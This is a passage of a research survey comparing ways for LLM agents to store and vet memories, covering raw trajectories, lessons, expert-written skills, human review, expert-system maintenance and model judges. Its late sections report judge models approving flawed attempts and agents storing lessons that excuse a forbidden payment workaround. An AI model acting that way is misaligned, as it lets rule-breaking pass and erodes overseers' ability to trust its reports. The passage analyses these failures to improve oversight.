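| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Average | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 52.9 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine settings. In the other two, both with Gemma, Reflexion beat it on ALFWorld by about one task out of 134, and the agent that stored both trajectories and lessons beat it on ScienceWorld. On average, storing only trajectories scored 4.5 points higher than storing only lessons, and Anti-Persistence scored another 6.4 points higher.

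The comparison closest to the paper's main claim changes only whether the advice is later deleted or stored for future tasks. Storing it cut Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop, and Qwen's by 3.3 and 6.7 points respectively. Screening the lessons didn't remove the problem. When GPT-5.5 approved each new skill before storage, an agent that stored only lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop, but adding the approved skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. The paper doesn't report run-to-run variation for the screening test.

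Anti-Persistence's lead over storing only trajectories is less robust. Using Qwen, the researchers varied γ, the number of trajectories retrieved and the number of log entries consulted, one at a time. On ALFWorld, all eight alternative settings still beat the agent that stored only trajectories. On WebShop, all eight scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below that agent's 50.7%, so Anti-Persistence won there only with its default settings.

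The paper also claims that Anti-Persistence needs the fewest model calls on average. It averaged 9.3 calls per task, compared with about 9.5 for trajectories only and for both kinds of record, and 10.2 for lessons only. But it made the fewest calls in only one of the nine settings, Llama on ALFWorld. A low count can also mean that the agent gave up early. With both kinds of record, Llama averaged 1.15 calls on ScienceWorld and completed 7.2% of the tasks. Calls are also an incomplete measure of compute, because a call that includes five whole trajectories uses far more tokens than one with a short lesson.

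### Whether agents use the lessons they store

Stored lessons may also help less than they seem to. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of four agent systems to see whether the agents' behaviour changed. Success usually fell sharply when they shuffled the steps of stored trajectories or swapped in trajectories from unrelated tasks. But corrupting stored lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant lessons or strings of symbols, often made almost no difference.

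ReasoningBank gives the clearest result because it supplies the agent with only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols made little difference. An agent that ignored the symbols should have done about as badly as one with no lessons. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a block of text in that part of the prompt, whatever it contains.

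When agents attend to a lesson, they can still misread it. Zhao and colleagues examined tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. On shopping tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash drifted from the user's goal in 45% of these failures, trusted wrong assumptions about the page in 32%, and jumped to a conclusion in 23%. The researchers blame vague lessons and the models' tendency to give the current attempt more weight than retrieved text. The gap between trajectories and lessons was smaller on knowledge tests. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, altering either kind of record changed accuracy by at most five points. There the models could rely largely on what they already knew.

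These results also weaken the case against storing lessons, because a false lesson does no harm if the agent ignores it. But agents do follow some lessons. In one test for *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Qwen completed 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks with no skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Eko's Agent 7 also built taller towers once its false rule was gone. Agents may use specific instructions but ignore general advice, which would explain both sets of results.

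### Training a model to write the advice

A model is also easier to train if it writes advice when it reads the records, because the outcome of the current task arrives within minutes. The value of a lesson written today may become clear only when a related task arrives weeks later.

Zhou and colleagues used this to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the "curator" in a system called JitMem. For each training task, the curator read retrieved trajectories and wrote eight versions of the advice. A separate agent, which they did not train, attempted the task once with each version. Training favoured the versions that scored above the average of the eight. If two succeeded, for example, the average was 0.25, so each successful version counted for +0.75 and each failed one for −0.25.

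When Qwen3-8B was also the agent, JitMem completed 77.4% of ALFWorld tasks. SkillOS, which trains a model to write stored skills, completed 61.2%, and the agent with no memory completed 47.9%. On WebShop the figures, in the same order, were 32.8%, 16.5% and 9.8%. Without training, JitMem reached 60.5% on ALFWorld but only 11.7% on WebShop, slightly below an untrained version of SkillOS. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, untrained JitMem helped with telecoms tasks but not with airline or retail tasks.

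The researchers also modified the untrained system to condense each trajectory into lessons before storing it, and changed nothing else. Success fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points on ALFWorld and by 6.8 to 8.2 points on WebShop. Keeping the raw records therefore helped, though less than training did. JitMem stores only attempts a model judges successful, whereas Anti-Persistence also keeps failures to learn from.

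Wu, Fu and colleagues (*MemHarness*, 2026) suggest that adapting stored advice to the current situation may matter more than keeping raw records. Their system stores condensed strategies, each with a note of the situation it came from. Each time the agent consults its memory, the agent's own model compares that situation with the current one, then rewrites the strategy or rejects it. The system completed 85.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 76.4% for the same model trained without memory. Adding an ordinary memory of stored facts to that training lowered the score to 52.0%. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) instead trains a model to search the agent's past sessions when a request arrives. The training requests are invented, and each comes with a reference answer and a list of the sessions that support it.

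### What an agent without stored rules gives up

*More Memory, Worse Agents* acknowledges that deleting the advice leaves its effects in the trajectories, so a later model may draw the same advice from them. The records can also be one-sided. If an agent has only ever thrown its blocks, new advice drawn from its records will probably recommend throwing, because they contain no evidence about other methods.

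Raw records also take up much more room than lessons. Anti-Persistence did worse with ten retrieved trajectories than with five. Zhang and colleagues favour keeping raw episodes for now, but acknowledge that histories grow without limit and are hard to combine into something new. JitMem's agent used 9,800 input tokens per ALFWorld task, half as many as with ReasoningBank, but that figure excludes the tokens the curator read to write the advice.

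Advice drawn from raw records for a single task also can't be tested properly. Nobody would run FGSE's 40 trials on it, so the agent acts on an unchecked inference every time. If a script has passed good tests and does the same job every week, it makes little sense to work out the procedure again from old logs.

The best case for storing rules comes from IBM, which uses them in its own products. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026) describes a system that extracts one to three short lessons from each attempt and merges only those that have the same meaning. The 191 merged guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate on AppWorld from 79.8% to 89.3%, while compressing the lessons into 12 rules raised it by only 2.9 points. Most of the gain thus came from specific lessons that a summary would drop, which supports part of the argument for raw records. But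 Jayaram and colleagues also found that lessons pile up as near-duplicates and crowd other guidance out of the search results, and trajectories of similar tasks could do the same. They didn't test a version that kept only trajectories, so their results don't show which approach is better.

People can also read and correct stored rules. One of IBM's guidelines was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page. The system ranked this guideline highly because many attempts had produced it. A developer found it and rewrote it so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The failed task then succeeded, and the completion rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. With Anti-Persistence,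 the program would already have deleted the faulty advice, so the developer could not have corrected it, and a model could have made the same mistake on the next task.

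## Human review and the upkeep of rule libraries

The faulty IBM guideline on requesting pages of results stayed in use until a developer read it and found the mistake. Advocates of human review want such checks to be routine, with people writing the skills and lessons that agents reuse, or at least approving each one before the program stores it.

The case for human review starts from the need for evidence from outside the model. A person's judgment doesn't come from the inference that produced the lesson, so it counts as an external observation, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses the term. A person may also know things that no run of the agent would reveal, for example that a shortcut breaches a contract even though it passes every test. The effort looks modest too, because someone reads a lesson once and the agent may then use it in hundreds of tasks. But agents can write lessons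 much faster than anyone can read them.

### Skills written by experts

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same agents on the same tasks with and without skills. Each skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. The 87 tasks come from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and all but six would take a specialist an hour or more. Fixed tests determine whether the agent passes.

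A skill that contained the answer to its task would invalidate this comparison. Contributors therefore had to draw on public repositories or their own experience and write skills for a class of problems. The task instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to find the right one itself. An automatic check also rejects any skill that includes the task's file names, unexplained numbers or expected outputs.

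Across 18 combinations of a model and the program that runs it, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), probably because models learn more about these two subjects in training. Skills with at most three modules did better than larger or exhaustive bundles.

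Li and colleagues added a condition to three of the combinations, in which the agent first wrote its own skills with a skill-writing tool from Anthropic, then attempted the task with only those skills. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. The scores in the last column are the scores without skills minus the reported losses.

| Program and model | No skills | Experts' skills | Agent's own skills |
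|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 | 34.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.5 |

Skills written by experts raised the agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered their scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills. Li and colleagues examined the agents' trajectories to explain the losses. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written. In other cases, writing the skills took effort away from the task, or the skills contained errors stated with confidence.

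An earlier version of the benchmark showed an average gain of 16.2 points from expert-written skills and a loss of 1.3 points from self-written ones. The gain barely changed between versions, but the loss grew from negligible to large, so the size of the loss probably depends on how the agent writes skills.

Li and colleagues chose tasks in a way that favours expert-written skills. They rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the 16.6-point gain comes from good skills on tasks where skills matter. An ordinary skill from the two million in public collections would probably help less. The filter also widens the gap between expert-written and self-written skills, because the researchers did not select tasks on which self-written skills had helped.

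The third condition also doesn't represent an agent with a memory well, because its agents wrote their skills before they attempted the task and had no failed test or finished attempt to learn from. This is closer to the Rust experiment by Shinn and colleagues, in which reflection without tests lowered the success rate. An agent that writes a skill after a verified success has much more information to use.

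### A system that tests its own skills

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MUSE-Autoskill* that skills written by an agent can outperform skills written by people. Their system, MUSE, creates a skill when none in its library fits the task. The agent describes what the skill should do, and the system generates the instructions, any scripts and, for some skills with code, a set of tests. It runs those tests in a sandbox and adds the skill to the library only once they pass. If a test fails, the agent reads the error and repairs the skill. Written procedures and code without tests get a weaker check, based on trial runs and feedback from the attempt that produced the skill. MUSE also keeps notes on how each skill performed in past tasks.

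The main comparison uses GPT-5.5 on 75 SkillsBench tasks. On what Lin and colleagues call the "successfully covered subset" of these tasks, MUSE scored 85.24% with its own skills and 81.17% with human-written ones, but the other results are less favourable.

| Tasks | MUSE's own skills (%) | Human-written skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered SkillsBench tasks | 85.24 | 81.17 |
| All 75 SkillsBench tasks | 53.42 | 59.67 |
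| SkillLearnBench, 100 task instances | 48.0 | 72.0 |

MUSE scored 46.95% on the 75 tasks without any skills, so its own skills helped about half as much as the human-written ones.

The averages are consistent with a subset of 47 tasks and a score of zero on the other 28, since 85.24 × 47/75 is 53.42. If Lin and colleagues scored the tasks that way, the human-written skills averaged about 24% on those 28 tasks and 81% on the 47. The subset therefore leaves out most of the hard tasks, where human expertise is likely to help most. Choosing tasks by one method's success also favours that method. A four-point lead over 47 tasks is only about two tasks.

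The zeros may understate MUSE's performance, though. If they represent tasks where it failed to produce a skill, an agent in real use could still attempt those tasks without one. A score of about 17% on the 28 tasks would bring MUSE level with the human-written skills overall.

A test with a different agent, Hermes, gives better evidence for the self-created skills. Hermes scored 51.90% with MUSE's skills and 48.02% with the human-written ones. But MUSE checks its skills for errors, and none of the checks described above would stop a skill from including details of the task it came from, which the SkillsBench rules forbid in human-written skills. Such details could inflate the scores for MUSE's skills on the same tasks, with either agent.

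Both papers test Codex with GPT-5.5, and the skills it wrote itself helped it in one and hurt it in the other. The task sets differ slightly, so the comparison isn't exact, but how the skills are written seems to matter a great deal. On the full sets of tasks, MUSE and the three SkillsBench combinations all scored at least six points lower with skills they wrote themselves than with human-written ones.

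### What reviewers do and how long it takes

Both benchmarks test people as authors. Most organisations would probably ask them only to approve or reject what an agent has written, which is quicker. Good results for expert authors don't show that hurried reviewers would do well. Only one of the 19 systems that Badhe and colleagues compared relies on human review.

The quickest form of review is an approval prompt, which shows the user a proposed entry during a session and waits for them to accept or refuse it. The user can judge the entry while they still remember the task. However, they want to get on with the work, and a one-line lesson gives them little to check.

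A pull request, the usual way for programmers to propose a change to shared files, is slower. A colleague sees exactly which lines would change and the results of any automatic tests, and can ask for corrections before merging. Pull requests suit skills that a whole team will use.

With an editable memory file, the agent writes freely and people correct the file when they read it. The IBM developer made the repair this way. This approach causes no delay, but the agent can act on a false entry until someone notices it, and people are unlikely to read a long file closely.

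SkillsBench gives some idea of how much time careful review takes. Li and colleagues received 400 submissions from 142 contributors, each proposing a task with its skills. Four automatic checks first examined each submission's structure, whether the reference solution worked, whether a person had written the instructions, and whether the skill gave away the answer. A maintainer then spent at least 30 minutes on each submission that passed. That is at least 43 hours of review for the 87 tasks that remained.

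At 30 minutes each, the 380 candidate lessons from the FGSE run would take one person 190 hours to review, nearly five weeks of full-time work. At two minutes each, the review would take under 13 hours, but the reviewer could judge little more than whether a lesson sounds sensible. The calendar lesson about the word "reschedule" does, and a quick reader would probably approve many others that failed only on FGSE's counterexample probes.

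It therefore makes sense to run the automatic tests first, as Li and colleagues did. The reviewer can then concentrate on what the tests can't cover, such as whether a lesson conflicts with company policy. Reviewing only the 104 lessons that FGSE's gate accepted would take one person 52 hours at half an hour each.

A reviewer's attention is harder to measure than their time. Someone who has just read forty sound entries has little reason to read the next one closely, and a record of approvals doesn't show whether the reviewer was paying attention. An organisation could measure attention by planting false entries among the candidates, as GitHub did to test its agents' checks. If a reviewer caught all of 20 planted entries, the organisation could be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 14% of entries like those.

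### XCON and its thousands of rules

Someone also has to keep the library correct after entries are approved. Companies have done this with expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules drawn from the knowledge of human specialists. One of the best known was XCON, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation.

Digital's customers could choose from a wide variety of components. Some orders combined incompatible parts and others lacked essential ones, so technical editors checked the orders and wrote assembly instructions. This caused a bottleneck that several attempts at automation had failed to remove, according to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff. In 1979 John McDermott and several associates at Carnegie Mellon University developed a rule-based program called R1, which Digital renamed XCON. It completed and checked each order, then worked out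 where every component should go in the cabinets.

The number of rules grew quickly. The first three figures come from Polit, and the last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Time | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| Delivery to Digital, 1980 | about 750 |
| Digital's own staff take over upkeep, about a year later | about 1,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
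| 1987 | 6,200 |

Adding rules was the smaller part of the work. Soloway and colleagues put the yearly share of changed rules at about 50%, and Wright (1993) cites an estimate by Digital that 40–50% of the system's product knowledge changed annually. At 50%, 3,100 of XCON's 6,200 rules would change each year, or about 12 every working day. Much of this change came from Digital's own products. New options kept making rules stale, in the sense used for agent memory, and maintainers had to update XCON continually to cover them.

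Digital at first underestimated the staff it would need to maintain its XCON expert system. Most of the engineers in its maintenance group had no expertise in AI, and none knew the language XCON was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. When Digital acquired a second system, XSEL, which helped sales staff put orders together, the XCON group had no time to maintain it, and Digital had to train more people. It later set up a formal training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

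Rules also interfered with one another. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* explains that systems of this type made it very easy to add a rule, but new rules invariably affected the system's existing performance. Suppose one rule puts the disk controller in the first free slot, and someone adds a rule that a new network card must go in slot 1. If the disk rule runs first and takes slot 1, an order with both parts now fails, even though nobody changed the disk rule. To prevent this, whoever adds the network rule has to know about the disk rule, which gets harder as the library grows.

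Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 XCON was still performing satisfactorily but becoming steadily harder to change. To reorganise its knowledge and make maintenance easier, Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version would be to maintain, but Digital was still writing it, so they could judge only its potential. Digital continued to use expert systems, and in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), members of its team looked back on a decade of building them.

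### Rules that carry their own cases

Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney ran into similar trouble with GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. Compton and Jansen attributed this to the way experts explain their decisions. Experts justify why a decision is correct rather than report how they reached it, and the justification suits the context in which someone asked for it. It is accurate in that context but causes errors when a programmer turns it into a rule that applies everywhere. An agent's over-broad lessons cause errors in the same way.

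Their solution, ripple-down rules, keeps the context by storing each rule with the case that prompted it. An expert adds a rule only when the system has handled a case wrongly, and the program checks the new rule only for cases that the old rule would have decided.

In an invented example of adding a rule, a laboratory program writes comments on blood tests. Its only rule is to write "High potassium, check kidney function" if potassium is above 5.5. With the rule, it stores patient A's case, which led a pathologist to write the rule. The program then gives patient B the same comment, but the pathologist disagrees because red blood cells in B's sample had burst, which releases potassium and makes the reading unreliable. The program shows the two cases side by side.

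| Feature | Patient A (stored case) | Patient B (new case) |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Creatinine, which rises when the kidneys work poorly | high | normal |
| Sample | intact | burst cells |
| Age | 71 | 34 |

The pathologist enters the correct comment, "Damaged sample, repeat the test", and chooses a feature that justifies it. If she chooses "potassium above 6", the program requires another condition, because patient A also meets this one and would get the wrong comment. If she chooses "burst cells", patient A's comment stays the same. The program stores the new rule as an exception to the first one, together with patient B's case.

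From then on, the program checks the exception only when potassium is above 5.5. It skips the exception for a damaged sample with a reading of 4.5, so the addition can't change any report the first rule doesn't apply to. If the exception later gives a wrong comment for patient C, the pathologist adds an exception to the exception, and the program compares C with B. She never needs to know the rest of the library, knowledge that XCON's maintainers increasingly lacked.

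The check protects the stored cases, but the expert still has to choose the right reason, and this limit matters for agents too. "Normal creatinine" also separates patient B from patient A, so the program would have accepted it as the reason. The program would then wrongly report a damaged sample for a later patient with healthy kidneys, an intact sample and truly high potassium.

### How much work ripple-down rules take

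The first such system in routine use was PEIRS, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that it ran from 1991 to 1995 and reached about 2,000 rules, all built by a trainee pathologist. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments, which a pathologist checked. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't exchange cases with it.

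Pacific Knowledge Systems then sold the method to laboratories. Its customers' pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training, whereas Digital's maintainers needed about a year. The largest rule base has about 16,000 rules. In another, which reached 3,000 rules over eight years, adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and at most ten hours in each later year. That is at most 98 hours in total, or about two minutes a rule, which agrees with the reported median of a minute or two. Additions showed no sign of slowing as the library grew.

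Compton invented the method these figures favour and was closely involved in them. He holds a small stake in the company, and some of the numbers come from its website. The figures also count only the time spent adding rules, not the time the pathologist has already spent reading the report and noticing what is wrong with it.

The difference in task may also partly explain the contrast with XCON. In *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton describes the method as proven and commercialised for classification, where the program assigns a label or comment to a case. For configuration, XCON's task, he claims only that research has shown it can work. In a configuration problem, each placement limits the ones that follow, so an exception added at one step can affect later steps. Much of what agents do is closer to configuration than to classification.

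### Applying this to agent skills

Maintaining an agent's library will probably resemble maintaining XCON in some ways. Its entries will go out of date as products, websites and policies change, and they will interact. If half of a library of 100 skills needed changing each year, someone would have to repair and check about one a week even if the agent never learned anything new. XCON was still performing well when it had already become difficult to change, so an agent's good performance doesn't show that its library is easy to maintain.

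An expert system like XCON runs every rule whose conditions hold, in the same way each time, but a language model may follow, misread or ignore a skill it reads. Li and colleagues found that agents often opened the right skill and still failed the task. A model may recognise that a badly worded rule doesn't apply, where XCON would have run it, but interference between entries is harder to trace because nobody can list which ones shaped a given action.

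Comparing a new case with stored ones is also harder for agents. A laboratory case is a short table of results, so a program can immediately list the differences between two patients and check a new condition against the old case without running anything. An agent's case is a trajectory with no fixed set of features, so a model would have to decide which differences matter. Checking an old case means replaying the task several times.

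Ripple-down rules still suggest a useful way to store lessons. Each correction could be stored with the trajectory that prompted it and apply only where the earlier advice applied. In the formatter example, a developer would add an exception for projects without a formatting check and leave the original lesson unchanged. Truth maintenance would withdraw a lesson whose premises had failed, whereas ripple-down rules keep the general lesson and add exceptions that limit where it applies. Those exceptions would need pruning as they accumulate, because the method as described protects old cases and has no built-in way to detect when one is out of date.

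A variant of the method may suit agents even better. *Paul Compton's home page* describes using ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another system, for example to improve the detection of duplicate invoices. The other system's answer stands unless an exception overrides it, and people write exceptions only for its errors. With an agent, the model's ordinary behaviour would be the default, and memory would hold only corrections that a person had confirmed. The library would stay small where the model is already competent.

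Laboratories also offer a model for allocating limited review time. The pathologists who used PEIRS reviewed its comments, and a wrong comment led to a new rule. Pacific Knowledge Systems lets laboratories set how much checking each kind of report needs, and across its customers more than 80% of patient-specific reports now go out without a person validating them. An agent's owner could similarly review the first few tasks in which the agent uses a new lesson, then check less often if the results are good. Seeing what a lesson does would make it easier to judge than reading it in a queue of proposals.

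This works in a laboratory because a pathologist can look at a report and know the right comment. The developer of a coding agent can often judge its work too, by running the code. But someone reviewing an agent's negotiation with a supplier or its marketing plan may not know for months whether it was right, and until then has no confirmed error to base an exception on.

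## Whether a model can approve its own lessons

When people can't review every lesson, the cheap alternative is to have a model approve them, perhaps the same model that did the task. Studies of self-correction give reason to doubt this approach, since models often fail to detect their own mistakes without a test result or some other outside signal. But approving lessons is easier than self-correction, because the model only has to reject bad lessons more often than good ones, without repairing them. Even a mediocre judge might manage that.

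### What a model's filter does to memory

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested such a judge on three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent names the type of attack in a sample of network traffic. Each agent's memory stores past tasks and what the agent did, and the agent uses the one to four records that best match a new task. These are records rather than lessons, but deciding what to store is much the same problem.

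The researchers compared a small, fixed memory with three ways of adding to it: storing every attempt, storing only the attempts a model approves, and storing only those that agree with the known correct answer. Checking against the correct answer stands in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent did correctly.

| What the program stores | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
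|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that agree with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

With all three agents, the model's filter scored higher than storing everything, and with EHRAgent it more than doubled the score. But with AgentDriver it scored lower than adding nothing to memory, and 14 points lower than the filter that used correct answers.

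EHRAgent's filter checked only whether the agent had ended an attempt with the word that signals a finished task, and stored the attempt if it had. It stored about 1,780 new records, although the agent answered only about 750 of the 2,392 questions correctly, so most of what it stored was wrong. Its large gain over storing everything probably came from leaving out attempts the agent never finished.

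Wrong records matter because agents tend to copy what they retrieve. Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern called experience-following. For EHRAgent, they measured how similar the questions were in meaning and compared the answers using a tool for detecting plagiarised code. Copying a correct record helps the agent, but an agent that copies a mistake may then store its copy, so that it retrieves two wrong records instead of one for the next similar task.

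To see how far mistakes spread, the researchers compared AgentDriver with a version that retrieved the same records but saw the correct path in each. When AgentDriver stored everything or relied on the model's filter, it fell further behind this version as it did more tasks. With the filter based on correct answers, it started behind but eventually caught up.

The quality of the judge also mattered for deletion. In one experiment, the program removed any record that the agent had retrieved several times with poor average results. When results were scored against the correct answers, CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the model scored them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the program deleted useful records.

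### A model grading its own attempts

The best case for self-approval comes from *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The agent's own model read each trajectory and labeled it a success or a failure without seeing the right answer. It then wrote up to three lessons explaining why a success had worked or how to avoid a failure. On WebArena, this memory raised the success rate by 4.6 to 8.3 points across three models.

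Those grades were often wrong. On the shopping tasks, the judge agreed with the benchmark 72.7% of the time. To test how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues flipped a random share of the benchmark's correct labels. Perfect labels gave the best result, but success rates hardly changed between 70% and 90% label accuracy, so they concluded that the method tolerates an imperfect judge.

However, random flips are easy to tolerate. If a judge mislabels one search task by chance, it will probably label the next one correctly, leaving the agent with one bad lesson among several good ones. A real judge that mistakes an unsorted list for a sorted one may do so every time, and then all the resulting lessons share the same error. ReasoningBank also stores lessons from both successes and failures, so the label affects only how it writes a lesson. The test is therefore weak evidence about a gate,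 where a wrong verdict lets a bad lesson in or keeps a good one out.

Real judges also tend to err toward approval. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested models from at least 13 families as judges of agents that worked with websites, desktop programs and robots. The judges often approved flawed attempts and wrote out reasons for doing so, and in the worst results they detected only half of the failures. The bias remained when the judge and agent used different models, and it limited how much majority voting could help.

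Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and the judge approves 90% of the successes and half of the failures. It approves 36 successes and 30 failures, so 45% of what it approves is failures. Without the judge, the figure would be 60%.

Part of this bias comes from the judging procedure. Andrade and colleagues first showed the model only the task and the starting screen and had it describe a good attempt, then had it judge the actual attempt against that description. This raised the share of failures it detected by up to 25 points, without a second model or any new evidence.

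### The self-confirmation trap

A judge that approves flawed attempts produces a kind of bad lesson that *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the self-confirmation trap. The agent makes a mistake during the task, then stores a lesson that recommends or excuses it. In the paper's example, the rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries it anyway, the payment fails, and the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order. It stores advice to reorder the steps and try again. An accurate note that the payment had failed wouldn't count as a trap. An error that first appeared when the model wrote the lesson wouldn't count either, so the trap rate leaves out some false lessons.

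The EDV method (execute, distill, verify) divides the work among three models. Two of them each attempt the task twice without seeing each other's work. The third checks the four attempts against the task's rules and the tools' responses, then drafts one to three lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, with instructions to reject it by default, and the program stores a lesson only if both approve. No model sees the correct answers, and the reviewers don't run anything to test a lesson.

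Three people then checked stored lessons from retail customer-service tasks with at least one failed attempt, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. With direct reflection, where the agent draws lessons from a single attempt and stores them all, 22% of the lessons were traps, compared with 16% for ReasoningBank, 11% for a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts by one model, and 5% for EDV. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many lessons were checked.

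Agents did worse when they retrieved the traps. On new retail tasks chosen because the search returned a confirmed trap, the agent succeeded in 40% of 60 runs. Deleting the trap raised the success rate to 55%, and correcting it raised the rate to 65%.

To find out what the reviewers contribute, the researchers had people mark each lesson in one pool of drafts as correct or incorrect, and applied several storage rules to the same pool.

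| Rule | Stored lessons that are correct (%) | Correct lessons lost (%) | False lessons stored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 80.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer A approves | 90.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Reviewer B approves | 91.7 | 12.0 | 32.0 |
| Both approve | 96.5 | 18.0 | 12.0 |

Requiring both approvals discards nearly a fifth of the correct lessons. This is probably worthwhile if the agent can manage without a given lesson, but not if the lost lessons warn about serious mistakes.

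It is less clear that the review improves results on tasks. With EDV's lessons, an agent passed 86.6% of the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, compared with 76.4% without a memory. But that test, like most in the paper, repeated the tasks that had produced the lessons. When the researchers used separate tasks for writing and testing the lessons, EDV scored 85.1%, the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank 81.1%, and direct reflection 76.5%, which was about the same as having no memory.

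Removing only the review from EDV lowered its score on repeated retail tasks from 88.6% to 87.1%. Adding the same two-reviewer rule to the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank raised its score by 0.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing several attempts, as it did with Hippo. EDV scored between 86.6% and 87.1% when one model filled every role, so using different models also helped a little.

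### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Two reviewers are worth much less than they seem if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each passes a false lesson with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, both pass it with probability p². If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The second term comes from the definition of ρ. The chance of a joint mistake can exceed p² by at most p(1 − p), which happens when the reviewers always make the same mistakes, and ρ is the fraction of that maximum that actually occurs. For reviewers who each miss 30% of false lessons, the results are:

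| Correlation between the reviewers' mistakes | False lessons that both approve (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.4 | 17.4 |
| 0.6 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 30.0 |

An independent second reviewer would stop 70% of the false lessons that the first let through, but only 28% if the two reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.6.

EDV's two reviewer models missed 40% and 32% of the false lessons when each worked alone. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 12.8% of the false lessons (0.40 × 0.32), and the measured figure was 12%. On these numbers, the models shared no more mistakes than chance would produce, which is the paper's most encouraging result for review by several models.

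The result may rest on very few lessons. Zhu and colleagues give no counts, but their percentages fit a pool of 125 candidate lessons, 25 of them false. Reviewer A would then have missed ten of the false lessons and reviewer B eight, including three that both missed. For three out of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%. If the reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.6, we would expect both to miss 26.5% of the false lessons, or between six and seven, which is still inside the interval. The pool could also have been a multiple of 125, which would make the result firmer.

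### How alike different models' mistakes are

Larger studies of other tasks find that models' mistakes overlap strongly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for the company, so better models may make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be the same. A model used as a judge also gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given.

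Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine judges from seven model families decided how one sentence relates to another (whether it follows, for example), and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A panel of k judges is then worth

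k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which for nine judges is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. However many judges join, the figure can't rise above 1/0.39, or 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the correlation to 0.46.

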